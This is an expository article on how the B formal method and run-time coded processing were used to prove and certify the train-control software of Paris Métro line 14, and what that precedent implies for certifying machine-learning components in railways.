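# Certification of B software on the Paris Métro and of Common Criteria products as a precedent for AI components

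## What certification requires, and the question AI components raise

Certification is a written statement, by a body other than the developer, that a product meets stated requirements. Regulators and customers have asked for software certification for decades, mostly where a fault could kill people or let an intruder in. Two procedures have especially long records. Driverless trains have run on line 14 of the Paris Métro since 1998, using safety software that engineers wrote and proved in the B method. In this method, engineers build a program as a mathematical model and turn it into code, with a proof at each step. The Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), governs how licensed laboratories examine the security of IT products such as smart cards.

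Both procedures developed around software that people write to a specification, a statement of what a component must do that is precise enough to check the component against. An AI component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training data rather than from instructions somebody wrote.

### A limit point and a stop signal

Trackside computers on line 14 send every automatic train a "target". *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000), named after the METEOR project, defines it as a physical point on the line that the train may not pass. The target arrives as a message, so the onboard computer works with numbers. If *x* is the position of the front of the train and *L* is the target, then *x* ≤ *L* must hold in every state the software can reach. Engineers call such a condition an invariant. It covers every speed and timetable, including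 those nobody thought of, and a simple comparison shows whether it holds in any given state. The paper describes other rules of this type, which list situations that must never arise, such as a target that overtakes another train.

The designers also allowed for trains with drivers on line 14, and these drivers get the order to stop from a signal beside the track. If a camera and a neural network replaced the driver's eyes, the input would be a grid of brightness values, perhaps a few million of them, and the output should be "stop signal" or "no stop signal". Nobody knows how to write a condition on pixel values that identifies the grids containing a stop signal. The sun may be low, a branch may hide half the lamp, or the red light may belong to an advertisement or to the neighbouring track. People can only collect pictures and label them, and the network learns from the labels.

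What the train should do is equally clear in both cases. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council study for the US National Academies, distinguishes requirements from specifications. A requirement concerns the physical world, such as that the train stops before a certain point. A specification concerns the software's interface, meaning which signals it receives and which it sends. Assumptions about the surroundings connect the two. If the sensors report the distance correctly and the brakes deliver their rated force, software that meets its specification keeps the train behind the point. With the camera, the requirement is unchanged but the specification is missing, because the interface consists of pixels.

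Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, illustrate this difficulty with the word "pedestrian". They are engineers from Airbus, Thales, the French railway company SNCF and other firms that need certificates for what they build. One dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing it with "person" leads to "human", and the chain of definitions never ends in anything a computer could measure in an image. They concede that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but it causes the most trouble in the tasks where machine learning does well. They conclude that the training data form part of the specification, and that in some cases data may be the only way to specify the function.

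The contrast is not absolute. Factories make railway signs to a drawing, and *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) gives specifications for some critical signs. A conventional image-processing program then checks each sign that a neural network reports. This catches false reports of signs, but not a stop signal that the network overlooks, which is the more dangerous mistake.

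### The four ingredients

*Conformity assessment*, a guide from the international standards organisation ISO, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. This covers two of the four ingredients, the requirements and the independent judge. The third, evidence, is part of the related term attestation, which ISO defines, in wording reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, as a statement based on a decision that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. According to a note to that definition, the assurance carries no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Permission to operate is therefore a separate act, usually by a public authority, and a product can hold a certificate without it.

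European railways separate the steps of certification. The developer first assembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An assessor independent of the developers then examines the system and the case and writes a report, which may attach conditions to operation. According to Delseny and colleagues, the authority can consider an application for approval only after these steps. The burden of proof stays with the developer throughout. The National Academies committee took the same position on software in general, saying that buyers and regulators should treat it as "guilty until proven innocent".

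The definitions make the question of how independent an assessor must be seem more settled than it is. ISO reserves the word "certification" for third parties, as Gaia-X's *Certification* notes, and has no special term for an assessment by the customer. On line 14, the customer did much of the assessment. Delseny and colleagues use "certification" broadly enough to cover cases without an external authority, which fits the métro better than ISO's usage does. A customer who will answer for any accident has good reason to examine the evidence closely, but also a reason to want the line open on time.

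### Accidents and attackers

In engineering, safety concerns accidents. Railway signalling exists to prevent collisions and derailments, and when something goes wrong, the main protective measure is to stop all trains and cut the traction power (Chartier, 2007, *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*). This fallback is a large advantage that aircraft lack, because a stopped train is safe in most circumstances.

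RATP, the public transport authority that operates the métro, ordered line 14's control system from Matra Transport International. The supplier is now Siemens Mobility France, according to *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* by CLEARSY, which develops the proof tool for the B method. RATP's policy was to validate the supplier's safety software a second time, using different methods from the supplier's. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) notes that Siemens has since adapted the control system for many other metro lines, including line 4 in Paris.

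Evidence of security has to account for people who mean harm. Unlike a natural hazard, an attacker searches for the one input in a billion that makes a program fail and, having found it, can supply it at every attempt. A low failure rate under ordinary use therefore offers little assurance. The National Academies committee asks that security certification take account of what an attacker might do and of classes of vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. Under the Common Criteria, national agencies run the certification schemes and license private laboratories to examine the products. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership, which the National Security Agency runs, does this work.

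If an AI component read signals, the railway's safety argument would have to cover deliberate attacks. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, describe adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The change may be too small for a person to notice.

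### Testing, proof and statistical evidence

Testing means running software on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but how much a passed test shows depends on what is being tested. A beam that carries forty tonnes will also carry thirty-nine, because physical quantities vary smoothly. Software has no such continuity, and the National Research Council committee concludes that limited tests can rarely give compelling evidence about its behaviour under all conditions. RATP had learned this on SACEM, an earlier train protection system for the RER A suburban line. *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) recounts that SACEM had already completed its validation when on-site tests revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then attempted a formal proof without any tool and found safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed. Bonvoisin concludes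 that proof is potentially superior to testing, though it was tests on the real railway that first revealed the problem. Because a test exercises the whole system, including its hardware and surroundings, the committee wants extensive testing even of software that has been proved correct.

Proof establishes that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. But software is correct or incorrect only with respect to a specification, as Butler and Finelli observed at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If the specification permits something dangerous, a flawless proof does not remove the danger. According to the National Academies committee, only a tiny proportion of software failures come from code that departs from its specification, and by far the largest class comes from mistakes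 about the requirements. Proof can also go wrong in practice, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Mathematicians can prove some things about neural networks too, for instance that no sufficiently small change to a given image alters the answer, but such a proof does not show that the answer was right.

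Statistical evidence comes from running a system under realistic conditions and counting failures, which gives a failure rate with a stated degree of confidence. If each demand on the system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/1000 and *n* = 4,600, this is about one in a hundred, so 4,600 demands without a failure are good evidence that the true probability is below one in a thousand. Testing takes too long when the required failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. With *k* copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is that figure divided by *k*, or about 114,000 years for ten copies.

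Railways require slightly less. They grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and the strictest, SIL 4, allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for each function. Even at 10⁻⁸, by Butler and Finelli's formula, ten trains would have to run for more than 1,100 years before the first expected failure. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare these rates with the typical target accuracy of AI models, 80 to 99 per cent, but accuracy must first be converted into failures per hour. A network that misreads one signal in a hundred, on a train that passes twenty signals an hour, makes an error every five hours on average. Not every misreading is dangerous, and a camera sees each signal many times, so dangerous failures would be rarer than that, but they would have to be at least twenty million times rarer to meet SIL 4.

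Faster computers have eased part of the problem since 1993, because engineers can now simulate far more testing than they could run in real time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulated environment and the test oracle, which decides whether an output is right, can be trusted. For a network that reads images, the oracle ultimately relies on a person's judgment of what each image shows. The test images must also resemble what the train will encounter, and Delseny and colleagues note that nobody can demonstrate this if the distribution of real situations is unknown.

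Engineers have long disagreed about which kind of evidence should count most. In 1998, Bertolino and Strigini described a "statistical" camp that wants reliability claims to rest on realistic testing or operation, and a "perfectionist" camp that wants convincing signs that the software has no defects. Littlewood and Strigini later concluded that proof and careful development support a probability that the software is perfect, but do not by themselves support a particular failure rate. This applies directly to line 14. The perfectionist approach is attractive at SIL 4 because gathering statistical evidence takes centuries, but it presupposes a specification against which the software can be judged perfect.

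### Where a complete specification is needed

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reported in September 2026 that railways currently keep AI components away from safety functions. A month later, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) found no standardised certification pathway for deep learning models in rail. Plans for fully automated trains outside closed systems like line 14 create pressure to find one, because such trains need to perceive their surroundings. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) describes the leading perception systems as mostly camera-based systems that use machine learning.

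The anomaly-detection survey attributes the missing pathway to non-deterministic behaviour and limited interpretability. Non-determinism seems the weaker reason, because chance enters mainly during training, and engineers can freeze a network before it goes into service so that the same image should produce the same answer. Limited interpretability is a real difficulty, but an assessor who understood every weight would still need to know which images should count as a stop signal. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) give a more fundamental explanation. They argue that programmers write rules deductively, while machine learning induces rules from examples, so the concept of a specification has to expand to include the data and the learning process, and most existing standards no longer apply.

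The remaining question is which of the four ingredients depends on a complete specification, and the métro and the Common Criteria can help to test this. The rule *x* ≤ *L* is complete in the sense that it determines, for every state, whether the software has kept the train safe. A complete specification need not fix every detail of behaviour in advance, and this one sets no requirements for comfort or punctuality.

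Proof needs a specification of that kind. Testing needs only a verdict on each case, which a person can often give by looking at the image, and statistical evidence needs such verdicts plus a fair sample. Permission may need even less, since one of the principles by which European railways accept risk, which Delseny and colleagues trace to French practice, allows a new system if it adds no risk compared with a similar one already running. An assessor might also judge an argument sound without a formula for every image. If only proof depends on a complete specification, most of the older procedure could carry over to AI components, but without the kind of evidence that made SIL 4 credible on line 14.

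## Specifying and proving the train-control software in B

RATP's interest in proof began with overcrowding on the RER A, where trains ran two and a half minutes apart. Cutting the gap to two minutes would raise capacity by a quarter and save the cost of building another line. The new protection system, SACEM, compared each train's speed and position with a safety curve and applied the brake if the train went outside it. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, who interviewed the supplier and RATP in 1992, report in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993) that SACEM was the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role.

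Pierre Chapront, of the lead supplier GEC Alsthom, knew that nobody could test such a program exhaustively. Around 1980 he came across a technique devised by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. For each procedure in a program, an engineer writes down what must be true before it runs and what must be true afterwards, then proves by hand that the code leads from the first condition to the second. On SACEM these proofs exposed bugs, some of them safety-critical, but they took 120,000 hours for 9,000 lines of verified code, or more than 13 hours a line.

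The engineers wrote their conditions one procedure at a time, and ended up with three sets of proved software without knowing whether they were consistent with one another. RATP wanted to "validate the validation". A team of ten, including some people from RATP and SNCF, wrote a specification from the top down, while others worked upwards from the conditions attached to the code, hoping the two results would meet. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who was then devising the B method, took part. Craigen and colleagues report 15 to 20 differences between the two results. Bonvoisin, of RATP, counts about 20 unsafe scenarios, all corrected before SACEM entered full service in 1989.

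The accounts of SACEM differ on what prompted the formal work. Bonvoisin presents it as a response to unsafe behaviour that appeared on site after testing had ended, but the supplier's engineers had been using Hoare's technique since 1982. Both can be right if the site trials prompted only the second, top-down effort. Dehbonei and Mejia, who worked for GEC Alsthom, support that order of events in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994). They recall that the certification authorities asked for an extra check on the handwritten conditions. When the team derived new conditions from a B specification, they were more complete than the handwritten ones.

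Engineers had written the original conditions with the program already in front of them. It made more sense to write the specification first and derive the program from it. Proof had not replaced testing on SACEM either, and the supplier saved nothing on tests. RATP was still satisfied with the result, and Bonvoisin reported in 2016 that nobody had detected any unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation.

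### How B became a condition of the contract

Proof by hand would not have scaled to a driverless line. *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* (Leuschel, 2021) recounts that Alstom, RATP and SNCF started a project in 1989 to develop tools for B and train engineers in it. The early toolset had a proof-obligation generator, an automatic prover, an interactive prover for what the automatic one could not prove, and a translator to the programming language Ada. GEC Alsthom tried the toolset on smaller projects first. One was a speed-control system for the Calcutta metro, with about 3,000 lines of code. Another, for French main lines, grew to 19,000 lines of Ada, and its engineers skipped part of the proof to meet their deadlines.

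In 1993 RATP paid to have this toolset turned into an industrial product, Atelier B. Two years later it required Matra Transport International to use B for the train protection software of Météor, the project that became line 14. No regulator had asked for this. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, which highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4, appeared only in 2001, according to Bonvoisin. The first large industrial proof of this kind therefore came about because RATP, after an earlier scare, made the use of B a contractual requirement.

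### From requirements to Ada

A B development starts with prose. System engineers describe in ordinary language what the software must do, and a safety team works out which states could lead to an accident. Designers then restate these constraints in the notation of B, which consists mostly of set theory and logic. Dehbonei and Mejia give the example of a train that must brake when it exceeds the permitted speed:

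current_speed > maximum_allowed_speed ⇒ emergency_brake = TRUE

No proof can cover this first translation, because only one side of it is mathematical. People have to check the model by reading it against the documents, which may themselves be incomplete. In *Formal Methods*, Abrial recalls a huge requirements document for an aircraft alarm system that left out the requirement that the system not give false alarms. The people who wrote it told him that everybody knew that. A program could have been proved correct against that document and still have given false alarms.

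The first model is abstract and consists of variables, an invariant over those variables, and operations that change them. An operation specifies a result but not how to compute it, and may allow more than one result. Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) describes the software for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, in which one variable is the set of track blocks that trains occupy. An invariant can then state that a block belongs to this set whenever certain sensor readings hold, before anyone has decided how a computer should store the set.

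Atelier B next generates the proof obligations. One is to show that the invariant holds in the initial state. Each operation has another, which is to show that if the invariant holds before the operation runs, it also holds afterwards. Proving them all establishes by induction that the invariant holds in every state the software can reach. If an obligation is hard to prove, the operation may contain a mistake, or the invariant may be true but too weak to support the argument, in which case the engineer has to find a stronger one.

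Refinement then brings the model closer to a program. Since Ada has no convenient counterpart to a mathematical set, the Roissy engineers replaced the set of occupied blocks with a table holding TRUE or FALSE for each block. They linked the two by requiring that the set contain exactly the blocks marked TRUE. Refinement also removes choices that the abstract model had left open, such as the order of two actions. Each step generates new obligations to prove that the abstract version allows everything the concrete version does.

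The last level uses only B0, a subset of B whose constructs correspond directly to those of a programming language. A translator turns B0 into Ada, which the engineers do not edit. For Roissy, Siemens ran two separate translations so that a fault in one would make their outputs differ. It also relied on special coding of the data to catch hardware errors during operation.

### A small example

Suppose a train is at position *p*, in whole metres, and must not pass the limit *L*. The invariant is *p* ≤ *L*. The abstract model has a single operation, *advance*, which may move the train to any point from *p* up to *L*. Proving the invariant takes one line, because every point in that range is at most *L*.

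The refinement measures the track in ten-metre blocks. A counter *b* holds a cautious estimate of the position, and the linking condition is *p* ≤ 10*b*, so the train may be short of the point the counter indicates but never beyond it. The program receives a request to advance by *n* blocks, which would move the train a distance *d* between 0 and 10*n* metres. If 10(*b* + *n*) ≤ *L*, the train moves and the counter rises by *n*. Otherwise both stay as they are.

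The proof obligation is to show that the new position lies between *p* and *L*, as the abstract operation demands. When the train moves, its new position is *p* + *d*. Since *p* ≤ 10*b* and *d* ≤ 10*n*,

*p* + *d* ≤ 10*b* + 10*n* = 10(*b* + *n*) ≤ *L*.

The last inequality is the test the program has just made. The distance *d* is not negative, so the train has not gone backwards either. The same line gives *p* + *d* ≤ 10(*b* + *n*), so the linking condition still holds for the new value of the counter and the argument works again next time. When the train stays, its position is *p*, which was already within the limit.

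If *L* = 100, *p* = 87, *b* = 9 and the next movement is *d* = 8, the linking condition holds, because 87 ≤ 90. With *n* = 1 the program computes 10(9 + 1) = 100, which does not exceed the limit, so the train moves to 95 and the counter to 10. With *n* = 2 it computes 110, so the train stays at 87. A move of eight metres would have been safe, but the program uses only the upper bound of 20 metres. Even when the train moves to 95, it can never use the last five metres before the limit, because any further block would take the counter to 11.

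Suppose a programmer had written the test as 10*b* ≤ *L*, leaving out *n*. With *n* = 2 and *d* = 8, the faulty program sends the train from 87 to 95, and a tester sees nothing wrong with the result. But the proof cannot be completed, because 10*b* ≤ *L* does not guarantee that 10(*b* + *n*) stays below the limit. Examining the unproved obligation quickly leads to the case *d* = 20, where the train ends up at 107.

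The correct proof still depends on *d* ≤ 10*n*, a claim about motors, wheels and brakes that work on the program cannot establish. If the train slid 14 metres on a one-block request, it would stop at 101 while the counter showed 10.

The specification has another gap, in the opposite direction, because it accepts a program that never moves the train. The abstract operation allows the train to go to any point from *p* to *L*, including *p* itself, so such a program satisfies every obligation, and its proof is easier than the one above. This is deliberate in a protection system, since a stationary train is the safe fallback. But the proof doesn't show whether the metro is useful to passengers, so the engineers still had to run functional tests. Leuschel reports a remark by Christophe Metayer, of the engineering firm Systerel, that every formal model, even a proved one, contained errors if nobody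 had animated it, meaning stepped through it on sample scenarios.

### What Matra reported

Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999), who worked for the supplier, published the figures for line 14 in *Météor*. The safety-critical software consisted of 115,000 lines of B, which the translator turned into 86,000 lines of Ada. The B code generated 27,800 proof obligations. Atelier B proved 81 per cent of them automatically, and 92 per cent once the team had customised the tool. People proved the remaining 2,254 interactively, by suggesting steps that the tool then checked.

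Abrial estimates that this interactive work took 7.1 person-months, which is surprisingly little for the core of a driverless metro. He calculated the figure from an average of 15 proofs per person per day, and it presumably leaves out the time spent rewriting models whose obligations could not be proved. The Roissy project gives a better idea of the total effort. Based on the breakdown in Atelier B's slides, proof took roughly 27 per cent of all labour there, and analysing the requirements and asking questions about them took another 18 per cent.

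Customising a prover means giving it extra rules of inference. A false rule would let the prover accept a false statement, and everything that relied on that statement would look proved, so the rules need their own proofs. The Roissy team had 290 rules to validate. A separate prover validated 243, and the engineers validated the other 47 partly or wholly by hand. False assumptions in a model are just as dangerous, since anything follows from a contradiction. Leuschel describes a fully proved model of a parsing algorithm whose axioms were later found to be inconsistent by an animation tool.

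Dollé (2007), in *B in Large-Scale Projects*, describes how the same supplier, by then part of Siemens, organised a later development for New York. One team wrote the trackside software and another the onboard software, while a safety team validated both. An expert reviewed each model against the written specification. A validator then checked its conformity again, and the developer had to show that any added proof rules were valid. An "expert" here was someone with one year of experience. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), who work at CLEARSY, likewise found in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that software engineers who could handle abstraction needed only introductory courses and close support in the first months, provided that each team had a specialist to turn to, usually one with a doctorate.

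Behm and colleagues wrote that Météor had convinced Matra of the advantages of B for large projects. In a passage that Leuschel reproduces, Didier Essamé and Dollé claimed that B was no more expensive than conventional methods and was cheaper over the whole process. The saving is plausible because the proofs replaced unit tests, which check each procedure separately. However, nobody also developed the line 14 software conventionally, so the comparison rests on the supplier's own judgment of what that would have cost.

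The most quoted result is that no bug turned up after the proof was complete. According to Lecomte and colleagues, this held through functional tests, integration tests, on-site trials and more than two decades of service. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) noted that RATP was still running version 1.0 in 2007, four years after the line's extension to Saint-Lazare. Nearly everyone who vouches for this record built the software, paid for it or sells the tool. RATP at least had a strong interest in hearing about faults, and its engineer Claude Hennebert called the software "almost perfect the first time", a remark CLEARSY often repeats. The claim also covers only departures from the specification, which the 27,800 proofs should already have ruled out.

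### Why this software could be proved

The engineers proved only the vital part of Météor's software, meaning the functions on which safety depends. They separated it from the rest early in the design, and according to Abrial it came to about a third of the whole. It covers the running and stopping of trains and the opening of train and platform doors. In the New York system, according to Dollé's slides, the B software calculates a train's position and the limit it may travel to, checks its speed and commands the emergency brake. The radio, the motor and the ordinary service brake are outside the B software. If the unproved software drives the train too fast, the proved software only has to detect this and apply the emergency brake.

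The vital part is also simple in structure. Every 350 milliseconds it reads its inputs, runs once from beginning to end and writes its outputs, as a single task that nothing may interrupt, so a proof about one cycle applies to every cycle. If tasks could interrupt each other, two tasks of only ten steps each could interleave in 184,756 orders, and an invariant would have to hold in all of them. Dehbonei and Mejia noted that they could not tell how well B would suit parallel software, since all their applications were sequential and fully deterministic.

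They also excluded pointers, memory allocated while the program runs, and floating-point numbers. Without pointers, an assignment to one variable cannot also change another. Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so adding a small number to a very large one may leave the larger number unchanged, and the ordinary algebra used in the example above no longer applies. Integers were adequate for a railway, where positions and energies need only limited precision. Météor also avoided some of the arithmetic by looking up speeds and energies in precalculated tables. Loops run over fixed collections, such as the blocks of the line, so the work in a cycle has a known upper bound.

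A neural network could satisfy most of these conditions. It performs a fixed number of operations on each image, needs no pointers or interrupts, and can often run on integers with little loss of accuracy. It is much larger than the software of line 14, which would make any proof harder. The form of the program would not rule out developing it in B, but the lack of a specification does, because refinement has to start from one.

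### Later projects, and line 14 today

B spread through urban rail, largely in communications-based train control systems, in which trains report their positions by radio and computers calculate how far each may go. Leuschel estimates that about 30 per cent of these systems worldwide use B. Alstom's product alone runs on more than 100 metros. Published figures on project size also show how much the tools improved.

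| Software | Lines of B | Lines of Ada | Proof obligations | Proved automatically | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris line 14 (1998) | 115,000 | 86,000 | 27,800 | 92% | Behm and colleagues |
| Canarsie line, New York (2006) | 273,000 | not given | 82,500 | not given | Dollé |
| Roissy airport shuttle (2007) | 184,000 | 158,000 | 43,600 | 97% | Atelier B |
| A typical onboard protection system | 101,000 | not given | 23,000 | 83% | Lecomte and colleagues |
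| Platform doors, Paris line 13 | 3,500 | none | about 1,000 | 90% | Lecomte |

Sources differ on the size of the main Roissy program, presumably because it grew before the shuttle opened. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* lists 186,440 lines of Ada and 62,056 proofs. By either count, the program was about twice the size of Météor. An automatic refinement tool produced 64 per cent of the B text, which made the code about 10 per cent less efficient. The largest B program that Lecomte and colleagues know of is a compiler with more than 300,000 lines of generated Ada, and they report no sign that the method had reached its limit.

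The requirements did not improve at the same rate. Siemens adapted the Roissy requirements from those for an existing shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and Abrial writes that this caused a number of problems, which the engineers discovered only while building the model. That was better than discovering them on the track, but the tool could not have supplied information missing from the requirements documents.

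For a small platform-door project, RATP wanted a controller that could tell when a train had stopped and opened its doors, without any connection to the train. Its first idea was to point two laser rangefinders at the track and run two independent image-recognition programs on the results. CLEARSY's engineers had ten months for the whole job and judged it too risky to design two such programs that would be independent and still agree. They instead used ordinary infrared, radar and laser sensors, and wrote logic in B that recognised the sequence of signals a stopping train produces. They could specify this logic, but they had to enter the final code by hand and therefore test it conventionally. In eight months and some 96,000 trains, they observed no fault.

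RATP could no longer require B by name, because European procurement rules mandated open competition and only Alstom and Siemens used B in the early 2000s. Its tenders instead asked for B or another method with equivalent power of proof. RATP gave suppliers that chose other notations a different proof tool to apply to the finished software. B has spread less outside railways than its advocates expected. Lecomte and colleagues have found that companies adopt formal methods when a standard or a customer requires them, or when the gain in speed is tenfold, and otherwise show little interest.

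The 1998 software no longer controls line 14. Siemens replaced the whole automation system under a 2018 contract, and the new one carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024, according to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*. When the line was extended in June 2024, CLEARSY announced that control software "initially developed using the B formal method" continued to keep it safe. Taken literally, this is true only if the new software descends from the old. That is quite likely, because Dollé wrote in 2007 that Siemens developed every vital function of such systems in B, with a few low-level exceptions. Siemens's description of the renewal does not mention B. The long record without a known fault belongs to the earlier software, which Leuschel still listed as version 1.0 in 2021.

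## Covering what the proof takes for granted

The proofs for line 14 are about a mathematical model. The trains depend on compiled code running on a physical computer, which in turn uses stored descriptions of the track and the trains. The proofs apply to that computer only if six other statements are true:

- The abstract model matches the requirements that people wrote in ordinary language.
- The rules of inference that engineers added to the prover are true.
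- The handwritten parts of the program behave as the model says they do.
- The translation from B0, the last level of B, into Ada preserves the meaning.
- The compiler and the processor carry out the Ada program correctly.
- The data about the track and the trains are right.

### Requirements, added rules and handwritten code

Siemens had engineers check the abstract model against the prose by reading the two side by side and running functional tests, as Dollé (2007) explains in the magazine *Le Rail*. They did not have to review the later models this way, because the proofs connect those to the abstract one. For the Canarsie line in New York, the safety team therefore examined less than half of the model. The engineers based their tests on the prose, never on the model, because a test based on the model would repeat any misreading in it.

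A small example in the article shows what a reviewer has to look for. The prose requirement is that a train in a forbidden zone must apply its emergency brake. Dollé's formal version is

train_position ∩ forbidden_zone ≠ ∅ ⇔ emergency_brake = TRUE

The double arrow means "if and only if", so the formula also forbids emergency braking in all other cases, for instance when a train is going too fast. The prose contains no such ban. Dollé calls the example simplistic, and a real model would include the other reasons for braking. But Atelier B could prove a program correct against this formula, and only a human reader would notice that the formula is too strict.

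The next step in the example contains an error that proof does catch. The program represents the train as the interval from *a* to *b* and the zone as the interval from *c* to *d*, and it leaves the brake off when *b* ≤ *c*. Dollé leaves the proof of this branch as an exercise, but no reader can complete it, because when *b* = *c* the train and the zone share a point and the formula requires the brake. The condition should have been *b* < *c*. Whether or not Dollé meant this as a trap, an engineer using Atelier B would have had an unproved obligation.

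Engineers might add a plausible but false rule to the prover, such as *a* ≤ *b* implies *ac* ≤ *bc*, which fails when *c* is negative. The supplier had about 800 project rules and 556 common ones to validate, and its engineers checked them by tool or by hand. They found errors in the rules but traced no faults in the code to them. A false rule can be harmless because its conclusion may still be true in the cases where it is used. The rule above, for example, gives correct results when *c* is a speed or length that is never negative. To be sure that a false rule was harmless, someone has to check every proof that used it.

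Some parts of the program were never fully developed in B. According to Dollé, they include the code for inputs and outputs and the code that holds the track configuration. The engineers described these parts abstractly in B and wrote the code by hand. Suppose the description specifies that a sensor routine returns a distance between 0 and 10,000, but the routine returns −1 when the sensor fails. Every proof that relied on the description is still valid as mathematics, but it doesn't apply to the actual program. Only reviews and tests can uncover such a mismatch. Timing also rests on an assumption, because B can't express real time directly. The model assumes that the software starts at constant intervals, which the hardware has to guarantee.

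### Detecting errors while the program runs

Siemens compared the outputs of two independently written translators, so an error would go undetected only if both made it. The company therefore did not need to prove either translator correct.

The Ada program then goes through a compiler and runs on a processor in a train, where electromagnetic interference can alter a value in memory. *Vital Software* (Dollé, 2006) describes how the B method guards against design errors while the vital coded processor detects errors at run time, whether they come from the compiler or the hardware. The suppliers of SACEM developed this processor in the 1980s.

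The idea is to store each value in a form that an error is likely to spoil. Schiffel (2011), in *Hardware Error Detection Using AN-Codes*, gives the basic formula:

code = *A* × *x* + *B* + *D*

Here *x* is the value, *A* is a fixed constant, *B* is a signature that identifies the variable, and *D* is a date that changes with every cycle. With *x* = 7, *A* = 61, *B* = 10 and *D* = 3, the code is 427 + 10 + 3 = 440. To check it, the system subtracts 3 and 10 and divides by 61, which gives 7 with no remainder. A nonzero remainder reveals an error.

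| What happened | Code found | After subtracting 3 and 10 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 440 | 427 | 0 |
| One bit in memory flipped | 444 | 431 | 4 |
| The program read another variable (value 5, signature 20) | 328 | 315 | 10 |
| The program read a value from the previous cycle (date 2) | 439 | 426 | 60 |
| An error added exactly 61 | 501 | 488 | 0 |

The check misses the error in the last row, and the program goes on with 8 instead of 7.

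The signature also reveals whether the processor has carried out the right operation. Adding the codes 440 and 328 gives 768. This contains the date twice, so the program subtracts 3 and gets 765, which is 61 × 12 + 30 + 3. The sum has the signature 30 whatever the two values are. If the processor subtracts 328 by mistake, the same correction gives 109. Subtracting the expected signature and date, 33, and dividing by 61 then leaves a remainder of 15 instead of 0. Because the signatures do not depend on the values, engineers can calculate them in advance and store them in read-only memory, as *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) explains.

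If errors changed the code at random, about one in 61 (1.6 per cent) would leave no remainder and go undetected. A single flipped bit is always detected, since it changes the code by a power of two, and no power of two is a multiple of 61. The real system uses a much larger constant *A*, which Dollé puts at around 10¹⁴, so about one error in 10¹⁴ goes undetected. Siemens also keeps the check information in a separate number, so the program can use *x* directly.

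A Météor computer runs one cycle every 350 milliseconds, or about 10,000 an hour. Even if it made an error in every cycle, one would go undetected only about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Chartier, of RATP, gives a theoretical rate of 10⁻¹² per hour for the coded processor alone, and 10⁻⁹ once the transmission between train and track is included.

Such figures rest on the assumption that errors are spread evenly over all possible remainders. Schiffel notes that memory faults usually change only a few bits, so the detection rate depends on the particular value of *A* as well as its size. In her calculations, far more of these errors went undetected when *A* was the prime 2,147,483,647 than when it was another prime of similar size. This prime equals 2³¹ − 1, so if two bits 31 places apart flip in opposite directions, the code can change by an exact multiple of *A*.

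At the end of each cycle, a separate fail-safe circuit compares the signatures with the expected ones. If they differ, it puts all outputs into their restrictive state. The expected signatures come from a program that analyses the Ada source code. If the compiler has mistranslated the source, the running program produces different signatures. Chartier therefore says the compiler needs no qualification of its own. Siemens could use a commercial compiler and an ordinary operating system. The argument holds only if the compiler and the analyser do not contain matching faults, an assumption Dollé justifies by their separate origins.

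Engineers still have to trust the checking circuit and its clock. Schiffel found no published measurements of how many errors the processor detects. As published, the design would let a program skip a whole loop undetected. Chartier lists another mechanism for detecting branching errors, so the version in the trains may not have this gap. The French transport research institute INRETS and the inspection company TÜV InterTraffic certified Siemens's version, which suggests they saw more than has been published.

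The code protects against accidental errors but not against attackers, since anyone who knows *A*, the signature and the date can compute a valid code for a false value. It does not depend on what the program is for, so it could detect a hardware error in a neural network's arithmetic just as it does in a braking calculation. But a network that misread a signal without any hardware error would pass every check.

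### Checking the track and train data

A correct program can still cause a collision if its data about the line are wrong. Météor's designers kept the data separate from the code so that the same program could serve different sections of track. Boulanger and Gallardo describe a single database that covered the track layout, the trains and constants such as cycle times. A generator produced each computer's data from this database, which kept the onboard and trackside computers from working with different versions of the line. The proofs relied on general statements about these data, and someone had to confirm that the statements were true of the actual line.

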